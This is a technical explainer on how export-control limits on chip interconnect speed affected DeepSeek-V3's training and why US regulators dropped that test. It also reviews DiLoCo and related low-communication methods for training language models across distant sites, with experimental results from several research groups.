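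Judging by DeepSeek's own figures, the H800's slower NVLink limited DeepSeek-V3's training less than it might seem. An InfiniBand port carries 50 GB/s and the H800's NVLink about 160 GB/s in practice. In the time a chip takes to receive one token's activations from another server, NVLink can pass on about 3.2 copies to other chips in the same server. DeepSeek allowed each token to use experts on up to four servers, so NVLink could have kept up with about 13 experts per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses eight, not counting one expert that every token uses. NVLink therefore had capacity to spare, and the network between servers was the bottleneck. H100s with the same InfiniBand ports would have had the same bottleneck, with more of their NVLink capacity idle.

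The training run was cheap for a model of that quality. DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours, which it estimated would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That estimate excludes earlier research and test runs. Nearly all of the hours were spent on pre-training, the main stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months.

DeepSeek puts the work at about 250 billion operations per token, so pre-training took roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip averaged about 390 trillion operations per second, including any time spent waiting. That is 39 percent of the H800's rated speed at 16 bits, very close to the rate in the worked example, but only 20 percent of its rated speed at 8 bits, which DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic. On either measure, the chips did not spend most of the run waiting for data.

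One successful run on 2,048 chips is weak evidence about much larger runs. The largest known training run in 2024 used more than ten times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, and companies such as Meta, Google and xAI were building clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. DeepSeek had designed a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs but deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints", so by its account regulation limited the number of chips as well as the speed of their links.

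### Why the Bureau dropped the link test

American officials had dropped the link test long before DeepSeek published its model. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote entry 3A090 to cover any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, however slow its links. The A800, at 4,992, and the H800, at about 15,800, both became subject to a licence. The Bureau also set lower thresholds for chips with a high performance density, which is computing speed relative to chip area.

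In its press release, the Bureau gave three grounds for removing "interconnect bandwidth": public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. In the rule itself, it explained that after the 2022 controls took effect, it had learned that some chips they did not cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. It wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 parameters but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The worked example broadly supports the Bureau's description, with an H800 doing about 86 percent of an H100's work in the same time and an A800 about 97 percent of an A100's.

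The Bureau's other explanations show that its view of links had changed. The 2022 rule had treated a chip's ability to exchange data with others as a reason to control it. The Bureau later added performance density to stop companies from buying a larger number of smaller chips that together would be as powerful as the restricted ones. It also extended the controls to some less powerful chips because, it said, a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use them to train large-scale AI systems. Both reasons apply only if a buyer can combine many chips effectively.

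When a commenter asked for a clearer definition of "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", the Bureau replied in the document that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. The revised entry has no such parameter, and the press release confirms that the Bureau removed it, so the reply was probably a drafting error.

The change ended sales of both chips almost at once. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, and Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then. But according to Fortune (2023), Nvidia disclosed on October 24 that the restrictions applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The Wall Street Journal estimated that the company could lose $5 billion in Chinese orders.

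### What the handicap did achieve

The slower links did raise costs for Chinese developers. A company that needed the equivalent of 10,000 H100s for tensor-parallel training would have had to buy about 11,700 H800s, along with the servers, power and space for the extra 1,700. That was a real loss when every large company was short of chips.

Companies could avoid some of the loss with better engineering, but this used some of each chip's computing capacity. DeepSeek wrote that the reduced NVLink speed "presents a challenge for high-performance workloads". To move data between InfiniBand and NVLink without holding up the calculations, its engineers wrote custom code in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language. They also reserved up to 20 of each chip's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic, for communication, or about 15 percent of them. DeepSeek asked hardware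 makers to build dedicated communication processors to take over this work. Few companies had engineers who could do what DeepSeek's did, and the rest would have been closer to the 17 percent slowdown or worse.

The rule caused only some of these burdens. Any developer that spreads experts over several servers has to move data between the two kinds of link, and judging by its figures, DeepSeek would probably have needed much of the same code for H100s. The burden that clearly comes from the rule is the loss of tensor parallelism as an efficient option. That loss hindered China's AI progress far less than the new generation of chips helped it, since the H800 was about three times as fast at arithmetic as the A100 it replaced.

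A stronger argument for the link test is that a fixed limit becomes more restrictive as chips get faster. Suppose Nvidia had made a new chip with triple the H100's computing and link speeds, and a Chinese version limited, like the H800, to 200 GB/s each way. In the worked example, each chip would have 210 GB to send for every second of calculation. The Chinese version would take about 77 percent longer than the original, whereas the H800 takes 17 percent longer than the H100. The gap would grow again with the next generation. This assumes developers would have kept splitting layers across chips and waiting for every exchange to finish, but DeepSeek did neither when it trained V3.

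## DiLoCo: many local steps between synchronisations

DeepSeek's engineers reduced the traffic inside a replica. Other researchers have worked on the traffic between replicas, which is much smaller but must cross the slowest links when the replicas are at different sites. In *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication training), Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind let the replicas train separately for hundreds of steps before merging their changes, instead of averaging gradients after each step. Many later methods build on theirs.

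### The algorithm

DiLoCo runs one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, each replica copies the shared model and takes H local steps on its own data without communicating with the other replicas. H, the synchronisation interval, was 500 in the main 2023 experiment.

DiLoCo uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, for the local steps. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with very small gradients still move at a useful pace. It also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which discourages extreme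 values.

In the outer loop, each replica subtracts its final parameters from the ones it started with. The replicas average these differences, a second optimiser applies the average to the shared model as if it were a gradient, and the next round begins.

```
w ← starting model
b ← 0
repeat T times:
    each replica i, separately:
        wᵢ ← w
        repeat H times:
            wᵢ ← wᵢ after one AdamW step on replica i's next batch
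        dᵢ ← w − wᵢ
    d ← average of all the dᵢ        (the only exchange)
    b ← μ × b + d
    w ← w − η × (d + μ × b)
```

Here w is the shared model, a list of P parameters, and wᵢ is replica i's own copy. T is the number of rounds, so each replica takes T × H steps. The difference between replica i's starting and final parameters in a round is dᵢ, and the average over the k replicas is d, called the outer gradient or pseudo-gradient. The momentum, b, is a running total of d in which past values shrink by the factor μ every round. The outer learning rate, η, sets how far the shared model moves.

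The last two lines of the pseudocode are SGD with Nesterov momentum, in the form given by *SNOO* (2025), a study of this outer step. Douillard and colleagues chose μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. With those values, the shared model moves 1.33 times as far as the replicas' average in the first round. If the replicas keep moving in the same direction, the momentum b grows to ten times the average difference d, and the shared model moves seven times as far as they do each round. If the average difference reverses every round, successive moves cancel out.

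Only the averaging line needs communication. Each dᵢ has one number per parameter, the same as a gradient, so the replicas send as much data as they would to synchronise gradients, but only once every H steps. AdamW's running averages stay on each replica. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising those too, which tripled the data sent and did not significantly improve the model.

### From local SGD to DiLoCo

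If η is 1 and μ is 0, the outer update replaces the shared model with the average of the replicas. This method is local SGD if the replicas also use plain SGD for their local steps. With H = 1, local SGD is the same as ordinary data parallelism.

Occasional parameter averaging dates back at least to the early 1990s. Brendan McMahan and colleagues popularised it in 2017 as federated averaging. They wanted to train a model on many people's phones without collecting their data, so each phone trained on its own data and a server averaged the resulting parameters.

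Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that averaging only every H steps can work as well as averaging at every step, at least for a class of convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a single bowl. If K workers each take T steps with b examples per step, the final error shrinks at the same rate as with constant averaging, provided that H grows no faster than √(T/(K × b)). This limit leaves out constant factors, so it describes how H can grow with the length of training but not which value to use. As a rough guide, the main DiLoCo experiment had 64,000 steps, eight replicas and batches of 512 text sequences, which gives a value of about 4, whereas DiLoCo used 500. Stich's guarantee also doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex.

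Earlier experiments were also discouraging. In a large 2021 image recognition study, Jose Javier Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues found that local SGD produced worse models with as few as eight local steps when there were 16 or more replicas.

Researchers in federated learning had already proposed feeding the averaged difference to a second optimiser. In 2020, Zhouyuan Huo and colleagues used Nesterov momentum as that optimiser. They trained two replicas of a small one-layer language model, using SGD locally and synchronising every 20 steps. DiLoCo combined Nesterov momentum with AdamW for the local steps, raised the number of local steps between synchronisations into the hundreds, and applied the method to transformers, the design used in modern language models.

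### The 2023 experiments

Douillard and colleagues trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and mostly tested the middle size. They first trained one copy normally for 24,000 steps. Eight replicas then started from that copy and ran 128 rounds of 500 local steps each. They also made the task harder by sorting the text into clusters and giving each replica a different one.

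They measured quality by perplexity on text that was not in the training data. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 15 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely next tokens. The table compares the runs after the first 24,000 steps.

| Run | Computation | Training time | Exchanges among replicas | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
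| One replica | 1× | 1× | None | 16.23 |
| Eight replicas, averaging gradients every step | 8× | 1× | 64,000 | 15.30 |
| Eight replicas, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 128 | 15.02 |
| One replica, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | None | 14.72 |

DiLoCo performed slightly better than ordinary data parallelism with 500 times less communication. The performance gain is probably not general. Douillard and colleagues list only one learning rate for the local steps, and larger batches usually work best with a higher rate, so the data-parallel run may have fallen short of its best result. The DiLoCo run also trained on about 280 billion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter, compared with the usual rule of thumb of 20.

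The DiLoCo paper tested values of H, the number of local steps between synchronisations, from 50 to 2,000. More frequent synchronisation gave better models, but reducing H below 500 helped little. Perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher at H = 1,000 than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the communication.

**Number of replicas.** Perplexity fell from 16.23 with one replica to 15.02 with eight, but only to 14.96 with 64. Each replica ran the same number of steps in these tests, so 64 replicas used eight times as much computation as eight for almost no improvement. Douillard and colleagues called this a limitation.

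Training was faster at first when the replicas received random samples of the same text than when each received a different cluster of it, but the final perplexity was about the same. With eight replicas, it was 15.08 for random samples and 15.02 for different clusters.

Nesterov momentum worked best as DiLoCo's outer optimiser. Plain SGD and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, did poorly, and Adam was also unstable.

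DiLoCo also worked when the replicas started from random parameters instead of a partly trained model, though perplexity was about 0.1 higher. It also helped with a single replica. Every 500 steps, the outer optimiser updated the replica's parameters using the difference between their current and earlier values. The replica learned faster and ended up better than with AdamW alone, so part of DiLoCo's benefit comes from the outer optimiser and not from merging replicas. *SNOO* and *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) later studied this single-replica version as a standalone optimiser.

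### Why the replicas can drift apart and still merge

With SGD, synchronising rarely changes only where the gradients are computed. Each local step subtracts the learning rate, α, times a gradient, so after H steps the average difference d equals α times the sum of the replicas' average gradients at each step. Data-parallel training would subtract the same kind of sum, except that with local steps each replica computes its gradients at its own, slightly different parameters. Researchers call this separation drift.

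Drift is limited because the replicas start every round from the same point. In Stich's analysis, the typical distance between a replica and the average of all replicas is at most 2αGH, where α is the learning rate and G is a bound on the size of the gradients. Learning rates normally fall towards the end of training, so the replicas then stay closer together for the same H.

Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, showed how drift trades off against other sources of error. They assumed a convex loss, SGD for the local steps, an outer update without momentum and replicas that all draw from the same data. Apart from constant factors, the remaining error is then at most

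D²/(α × η × T × H) + α × σ² × max(1, η)/k + L × α² × σ² × H

where D is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters, σ² measures how noisy the gradients are, and L limits how sharply the loss surface curves.

The first term is the remaining distance to the optimum, which falls as the replicas take more or larger steps. The second is gradient noise, which falls as more replicas contribute to the average. The third is drift, which rises with H and does not fall when replicas are added.

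The formula also shows why a separate outer learning rate is useful. If a developer halves α and raises η from 1 to 2, the changes cancel in the first two terms, but the drift term falls to a quarter. Each replica stays closer to the shared point, and the larger outer update makes up for the lost progress. This works only if α is already small, because the theorem's limit on α tightens as η × H grows.

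Momentum has a similar effect. Khaled and colleagues showed that it multiplies the outer learning rate by 1/(1 − μ), so DiLoCo's η of 0.7 acts like an η of 7. In their tests on language models of up to one billion parameters, Nesterov momentum consistently beat plain averaging. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also fits the theory, as the best outer learning rates for plain SGD in its main tests were between 1.2 and 1.6. In the 2023 experiments, however, Douillard and colleagues found that plain SGD worked best at 0.5, though they did not try values above 1. Khaled and colleagues note that a value below 1 can make sense when the replicas have different data, as they did in 2023, or when noise is high.

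*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) offers an explanation for why Nesterov momentum in particular works so well. In some directions, a replica reaches the bottom of the loss surface within a single round. The average difference then leads to the bottom, so any momentum left over from earlier rounds carries the shared model past it.

Suppose a model has one parameter and every replica finds its best value in each round. With Nesterov momentum and DiLoCo's settings of μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7, the shared model's error shrinks by an average of about 48 percent per round. With ordinary momentum and the same settings, the error swings back and forth, and the swings shrink by only about 5 percent per round. Nesterov's update damps the swings by adding the newest difference again on top of the momentum. Both kinds of momentum still speed up training in directions where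 replicas make slow progress.

Agarwala also found that, for the same total batch size, several replicas with infrequent synchronisation give a noisier result than a single replica, because each works with a smaller batch. Dividing the inner learning rate by the square root of the number of replicas and multiplying the outer rate by the same amount partly compensates for this, though less well with many replicas. With four replicas, that means half the inner rate and twice the outer rate, a trade much like the one in the formula above. Agarwala concludes that synchronising at every step is better if communication is not a constraint.

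All of this theory deals with simpler problems than training a language model. Agarwala studied linear regression, where the curvature of the loss never changes, and wrote that the theoretical basis for DiLoCo's results on language models remains "mysterious". In a neural network, the average of two good models can be bad, because the loss may be high between them. Experiments on other networks have found that copies of a trained model that are then trained separately can often be averaged without this problem. Douillard and colleagues drew on that work, but nobody has derived the finding from theory.

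"DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models" reports that its eight replicas moved in more similar directions when H, the number of local steps between synchronisations, was larger. It suggests that over many steps the random noise in each replica's gradients averages out and leaves a shared direction. But when the replicas had different data, their directions were less alike, and the size of their average movement was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of replicas. Averages of unrelated movements shrink in the same way, so much of each replica's movement was probably not shared with the others. The final model was still good.

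### AdamW causes a loss of its own

Drift accounts for only part of the quality lost with DiLoCo. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 178 and 512 million parameters with 8 to 96 replicas. They kept the total amount of training text fixed, so adding replicas made each replica's batch smaller. In one test they set H = 1, so the replicas averaged their parameters after every step and had no time to drift. The table gives the smaller model's loss on unseen text with AdamW. Ordinary data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.880.

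| Replicas | H = 1 | H = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.932 | 2.952 |
| 16 | 2.969 | 3.012 |
| 32 | 3.050 | 3.080 |
| 64 | 3.157 | 3.208 |

Between two thirds and 85 percent of the gap was already there at H = 1, because AdamW rescales gradients, and rescaling before averaging gives a different result from rescaling afterwards. Suppose two replicas have gradients of 3 and −1 for some parameter. Data-parallel training averages these to 1 and moves the parameter accordingly. If each replica instead keeps only the sign of its gradient, which is a crude version of what AdamW does, the two replicas take equal steps in opposite directions. These average to zero, so the parameter doesn't move. With more replicas, each has a smaller batch and noisier gradients, so such cancellations become more common.

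The two columns aren't exactly comparable, because Belilovsky and colleagues used plain averaging for H = 1 and Nesterov momentum for H = 30. They thought this difference might explain why H = 1 was much worse than H = 30 with Muon, another recent optimiser. They didn't test intervals of several hundred steps, where drift could matter more.

If the choice of optimiser causes much of the degradation, a better one should reduce it. On the 512-million-parameter model with 96 replicas, AdamW's loss was 12 percent higher than with data parallelism, even after Belilovsky and colleagues improved AdamW by having it average the squared gradients over more steps as the number of replicas rose. With SPlus, a newer optimiser that rescales gradients differently, the loss was only 2.1 percent higher than SPlus achieved with data parallelism.

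### Tests by other groups

The results from Belilovsky and colleagues provide an independent check on DiLoCo's original claims. With eight replicas, AdamW and H = 30, the loss was 2.5 percent higher than with data parallelism on the smaller model and 1.7 percent higher on the larger one. The method works, but they did not find the advantage over data parallelism that Douillard and colleagues had reported in 2023.

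In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result. They added DiLoCo to nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source program for training a small chatbot from start to finish. The model had about 550 million parameters. Eight replicas, each on one GPU, synchronised every 100 steps in pre-training and every 30 steps in the later stages, which teach the model to hold conversations and answer questions.

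Pre-training ran smoothly, but the loss ended up 0.15 to 0.20 higher than with data parallelism. The difference was much larger after the later stages. The DiLoCo model scored 24.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 33.0 percent for the standard model. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, it scored 24.0 percent against 43.6 percent. Acker and colleagues then ran the later stages on the DiLoCo pre-trained model with ordinary data parallelism, but this did not help, and the scores were 24.5 and 24.7 percent. They concluded that DiLoCo had damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair.

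There are reasons to doubt that explanation. Acker and colleagues did not measure the representations, and they tried only one set of hyperparameters. Their loss gap is also unusually large. With a similar-sized model and eight replicas, Belilovsky and colleagues found a gap of 0.045 with AdamW and 0.029 with Muon, although with shorter intervals and different data. Acker and colleagues' multiple-choice scores are about what guessing among four options would give, which looks more like a failure to learn the task at all than a slightly weaker starting point. They also describe their outer update as Nesterov momentum, but their formula is the one for ordinary momentum. If their code followed the formula, they tested a different algorithm.

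Google researchers, including DiLoCo's first author, dispute the finding in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They pre-trained five-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, using either data parallelism or a later, asynchronous version of DiLoCo, then gave both models the same further training. The DiLoCo model did better on grade-school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8), about the same on programming and multilingual questions, and worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (18.6 against 21.4). The researchers argue that the quality of pre-training is what matters, and that later training does not close an existing gap. This is consistent with the nanochat result, in which the DiLoCo model was already behind after pre-training. The method's own developers ran this test, but they used a model nine times as large and far more data than the nanochat test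 did.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) is another independent test of DiLoCo, on models trained on the same text many times. DiLoCo consistently beat local SGD. Compared with data-parallel training for the same number of steps, it did not reliably lower the loss on unseen text, but it improved scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, by about 1.7 to 3.1 percent. The loss therefore understated the quality of the DiLoCo models, the opposite of the nanochat result.

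The small-scale evidence therefore supports the main claim that replicas can exchange data a hundred times less often, or even less often, and still produce a usable model. The loss in quality is usually small with eight replicas and careful tuning, but grows with the number of replicas. Determining how this loss changes with much larger models requires scaling studies.

### What DiLoCo does for the 70-billion-parameter model

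In the example of a 70-billion-parameter model, two replicas of 16 A100s each send 140 GB per ten-second step, an average of 112 Gbit/s. With DiLoCo and H = 100, they send the same 140 GB once every 1,000 seconds, which lowers the average to about 1.1 Gbit/s.

In the basic algorithm, the replicas stop and wait during each exchange, and the average doesn't account for this delay. Sending 140 GB takes 112 seconds over a 10 Gbit/s link and 1,120 seconds over a 1 Gbit/s link. The table compares training time with that of a run that never waited.

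| Synchronisation interval | Average traffic, each way | Training time over 10 Gbit/s | Training time over 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 112 Gbit/s | 12 times as long | 113 times as long |
| 100 steps | 1.1 Gbit/s | 11 percent longer | 112 percent longer |
| 500 steps | 0.22 Gbit/s | 2 percent longer | 22 percent longer |

A 10 Gbit/s business connection would therefore be enough for H = 100, while an ordinary 1 Gbit/s connection would more than double the training time. Later versions of DiLoCo shorten the wait by spreading the exchange over many steps.

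DiLoCo does not change the traffic inside a replica. Each of the 16 A100s still sends about 220 GB of activations to its neighbours in every ten-second step, or 22,000 GB over 100 steps. Over the same period, each GPU's share of the exchange between replicas is less than 9 GB. The 2023 experiments also used machines with 16 A100s each. The machines were not all in the same place, and a server without accelerators carried out the outer update.

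A replica needs fast internal links only if its model is too big for one chip. Nanochat's 550 million parameters fit easily on a single GPU, so Acker and colleagues could give each replica one chip and use no tensor parallelism. Training takes an estimated four to ten times as much memory as the model alone, so an A100 with 80 GB could train a model of roughly four to ten billion parameters by itself. Above that size, developers have to divide each replica among several chips.

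This limits what DiLoCo can do for a developer who can't buy chips with fast links. A company with 16 A100s in each of two cities, and NVLink inside each group, could use DiLoCo to train the 70-billion-parameter model on both groups over a business internet connection. If the chips had no fast links even within each group, the company would still have to move 220 GB per chip at every step, and a longer synchronisation interval would not reduce that.

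## Streaming, compressed and asynchronous versions

DiLoCo makes exchanges between replicas less frequent but no smaller, so the traffic comes in bursts. To finish an exchange within a single training step, the replicas would need a link as fast as ordinary data parallelism requires. Researchers have since found ways to spread out the bursts, make them smaller, and let replicas keep training without waiting for each other.

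### One piece of the model at a time

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues at Google, 2025) divides the model into fragments of three layers, which the replicas exchange one at a time. The replicas still synchronise each fragment every H local steps, but they stagger the fragments. With H = 100 and two fragments, they exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so the replicas exchange one about every 12 steps, and each exchange is an eighth of the size of exchanging the whole model. This lowers the peak bandwidth needed but not the total data exchanged.

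The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit. If they send a fragment at step 100 and allow five steps for the exchange, each replica has the average change at step 105 and applies the outer update to the last shared version of the fragment. By then its own copy has had five more local steps of training, so it sets the fragment to a mixture of its own copy and the new shared one. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, overlaps of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent. Douillard and colleagues recommended no more than five steps, because longer overlaps saved little extra time. They used one step in their main experiments.

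Third, they used quantisation, which means storing each number in fewer bits. They sent changes as four-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign and three for the size, so that every value was rounded to a power of two. The replicas still did the averaging at 32-bit precision.

Making a hundred times fewer exchanges with a quarter of the bits cuts traffic 400-fold compared with data parallelism at 16 bits. A one-billion-parameter model trained with two replicas on 250 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.45, the same as with data parallelism. It did slightly better on HellaSwag (54.2 against 53.9 percent) and worse on ARC-Easy (41.9 against 44.2). At four billion parameters, the largest size in the study, the loss was 2.26, against 2.25 for data parallelism. Using four replicas instead of two slightly reduced quality, as in other DiLoCo tests. The paper's traffic table lists 441 terabytes for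 the shortest data-parallel run, but the training times beside it only make sense if the unit is terabits.

These runs tested model quality. The link speeds Douillard and colleagues report come from a simulator that estimates the share of time chips spend calculating. It covers only the links between sites. The table shows the link speed, in Gbit/s, at which the simulated chips spend 95 percent of their time calculating, with H = 100 for every version of DiLoCo.

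| Method | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 222 | 268 | 391 |
| Original DiLoCo | 23 | 34 | 49 |
| With fragments | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| With fragments and overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

In the last three rows, bigger models need less bandwidth. A three-layer fragment is a smaller share of a deeper model, and each training step takes longer, which leaves more time to send the fragment.

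In the 70-billion-parameter example, four-bit numbers reduce each exchange from 140 GB to 35 GB and the average traffic from 1.1 to about 0.28 Gbit/s. The model's 80 layers divide into 27 fragments of about 1.3 GB each, and the replicas send one about every 37 seconds. A 1 Gbit/s internet connection takes about 10.5 seconds to carry a fragment, so with an overlap of two steps the replicas would never wait. With the original algorithm, the same connection more than doubled the training time.

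Mixtures of experts are harder, because the replicas have to synchronise every expert. Douillard and colleagues simulated DeepSeek-V3 with steps of about 20 seconds and found that 4 Gbit/s was enough to keep the chips busy almost all the time, compared with about 1,000 Gbit/s for data parallelism.

DiLoCo also increases the data each replica must store. A data-parallel replica stores the parameters and AdamW's two running averages, and DiLoCo adds the shared model and its momentum, which makes the total two thirds larger. With fragments, a replica can keep most of the extra data in the server's ordinary memory and fetch only the piece it needs. For a 100-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2 percent more memory on the chips.

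### Sending only the largest changes

Quantisation alone can't go much below four bits. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Google researchers compared precisions on a two-billion-parameter model. Going from 16 bits to four raised the loss by 0.09 percent, but two bits raised it by 32 percent and one bit by 83 percent.

Replicas can also use top-k sparsification, sending only their k largest changes and treating the rest as zero. This worked badly in the Streaming DiLoCo tests, probably because the small discarded changes add up over a long run. To correct for this, error feedback has each replica save whatever it didn't send and add it to the next round's changes.

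Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined all three techniques with DiLoCo's long intervals in a method called SparseLoCo. One round goes as follows, where dᵢ is again the difference between replica i's starting and final parameters:

```
each replica i, after H local steps:
    eᵢ ← β × eᵢ + dᵢ
    sᵢ ← the largest entries of eᵢ, rounded to 2 bits
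    eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ
w ← w − η × (average of all the sᵢ)
```

The store of unsent changes, eᵢ, starts at zero, and β is 0.95, so older changes fade slowly. Suppose one parameter changes by 0.2 in every round, and a value must reach 0.5 to be among the largest. Without error feedback, the replica would never send the change. With error feedback, the stored value grows from 0.2 to 0.39 and then to 0.57, and the replica sends it in the third round.

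SparseLoCo has no outer momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues added top-k and error feedback to DiLoCo, the model got much worse. They suspect that momentum kept pushing the model along the few large changes the replicas had sent. They removed momentum because the error store, also a running total of past changes, serves a similar purpose. To check this, they gave each replica its own momentum and deleted its largest entries after each round, as SparseLoCo does with its error store. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for DiLoCo and 2.868 for DiLoCo without outer momentum.

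A replica also has to send each value's position, which takes more space than the value. SparseLoCo picks the largest entries within blocks of 4,096, so an uncompressed position takes 12 bits. A more compact code reduces this to 6.6 bits when the replica sends one value in 32. Each value takes another two bits, so the message averages about 0.27 bits per model parameter.

The researchers compared SparseLoCo with DeMo, a compressed optimiser that Bowen Peng, Jeffrey Quesnelle and Diederik Kingma published in 2024. DeMo replicas communicate at every step but send very little. Each replica keeps its own momentum, uses a discrete cosine transform (the technique behind JPEG images) to rewrite blocks of it as sums of waves, and sends only the largest components. All replicas then update the model using only the signs of the combined result.

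The table shows results for a 512-million-parameter model trained on ten billion tokens with eight replicas. SparseLoCo and DiLoCo synchronised every 15 steps. The data column gives the size of one replica's message times the number of exchanges.

| Method | Share of values sent | Bits per value | Exchanges | Data per replica | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism with AdamW | 100% | 16 | 2,445 | 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
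| DiLoCo | 100% | 8 | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 3.12% | 8 | 2,445 | 98 GB | 2.86 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 8 | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2 | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 2 | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

At its best setting, SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism while communicating about 900 times less data. DeMo's figures come from the developers of a competing method, so they may understate its performance.

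The saving on a real network can be smaller than in the table. Replicas' sparse messages cover different parameter positions, so replicas in a ring can't just add them up as they pass them on. In Sarfi and colleagues' ring comparison, every replica forwards each message whole. With eight replicas, each one sends seven messages of 17 MB per exchange, or about 120 MB. DiLoCo would send about 900 MB, so SparseLoCo's advantage is about sevenfold instead of thirtyfold. The advantage shrinks further as more replicas join.

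Long intervals also require sending a larger share of the values. At H = 15, sending 3.12 percent worked best. At H = 100, that share gave a loss of 2.96, worse than DiLoCo's 2.87, and the best result (2.82) came from sending 25 percent. At that setting, the replicas of the 70-billion-parameter model would average roughly 0.09 Gbit/s, assuming the most compact possible encoding of the values' positions. That is a third of what they would send with plain four-bit numbers, which is a useful saving but far below the ratios in the table.

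The quality results were similar on somewhat larger models. With two billion parameters, 16 replicas and H = 50, SparseLoCo's loss was 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for data parallelism. On a small mixture of experts, its loss was 2.741, compared with 2.803 for DiLoCo and 2.739 for data parallelism. Sarfi and colleagues also combined SparseLoCo with streaming on a one-billion-parameter model, where using three fragments cut the peak message size by a factor of three and left the loss unchanged.

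In actual training runs of a 512-million-parameter model, with the connection between replicas capped at about 300 Mbit/s, SparseLoCo reached DiLoCo's final loss about two hours sooner than DiLoCo did. In simulation, chips training a 70-billion-parameter model with SparseLoCo at 1 Gbit/s spent more than 95 percent of the time computing. Covenant AI, where Sarfi works, has also used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

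### Training without waiting for every replica

Streaming DiLoCo still synchronizes its replicas. Each fragment's average needs a contribution from every replica, so a slow or broken replica delays the rest. In a very large cluster, something is nearly always broken. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds.

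Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, lets the replicas, called learners, run independently. A separate program called the syncer merges their work.

Each learner trains with AdamW on its own share of the data and never stops to wait. For each fragment, it counts the steps taken and tokens processed since it last received an update to that fragment, and sends these counts to the syncer after every step. When a new version of a fragment arrives, the learner overwrites its own copy and resets that fragment's counts.

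The syncer holds the shared model and the outer momentum, and it runs on ordinary processors instead of accelerators. When a fragment is due, it waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. It collects the fragment from only those learners, merges their changes, applies the outer update with Nesterov momentum and sends the result to every learner.

The syncer weights each learner by the tokens it has processed since the last update multiplied by its tokens per step. Tokens per step are included because smaller batches give noisier gradients. Compared with a learner that completed 24 steps of a million tokens, one that completed only 12 such steps gets half the weight. One that completed 24 steps with half its chips out of action, and so half a million tokens per step, gets a quarter.

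The researchers also changed how the syncer averages the learners' changes. A plain average gets shorter as the number of learners grows. In the 2023 DiLoCo tests, it was about a third as long as each learner's change with eight learners and a quarter as long with 16. Developers would therefore have to retune the outer learning rate whenever they added learners. The syncer avoids this by averaging the lengths and directions of the changes separately. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

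A learner that drops out briefly resumes from its old copy of the parameters and catches up as new fragments arrive. A learner that has been gone for a long time first copies the parameters and AdamW's running averages from a healthy learner.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo performed in controlled tests

In most of the experiments, eight learners trained a model divided into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. One fragment was due for synchronisation at each step, so each fragment was synchronised every 24 steps, and the system allowed two steps for the round trip. The quorum was one learner, but a grace period of up to one step let others contribute so that the syncer would not merge learners one by one.

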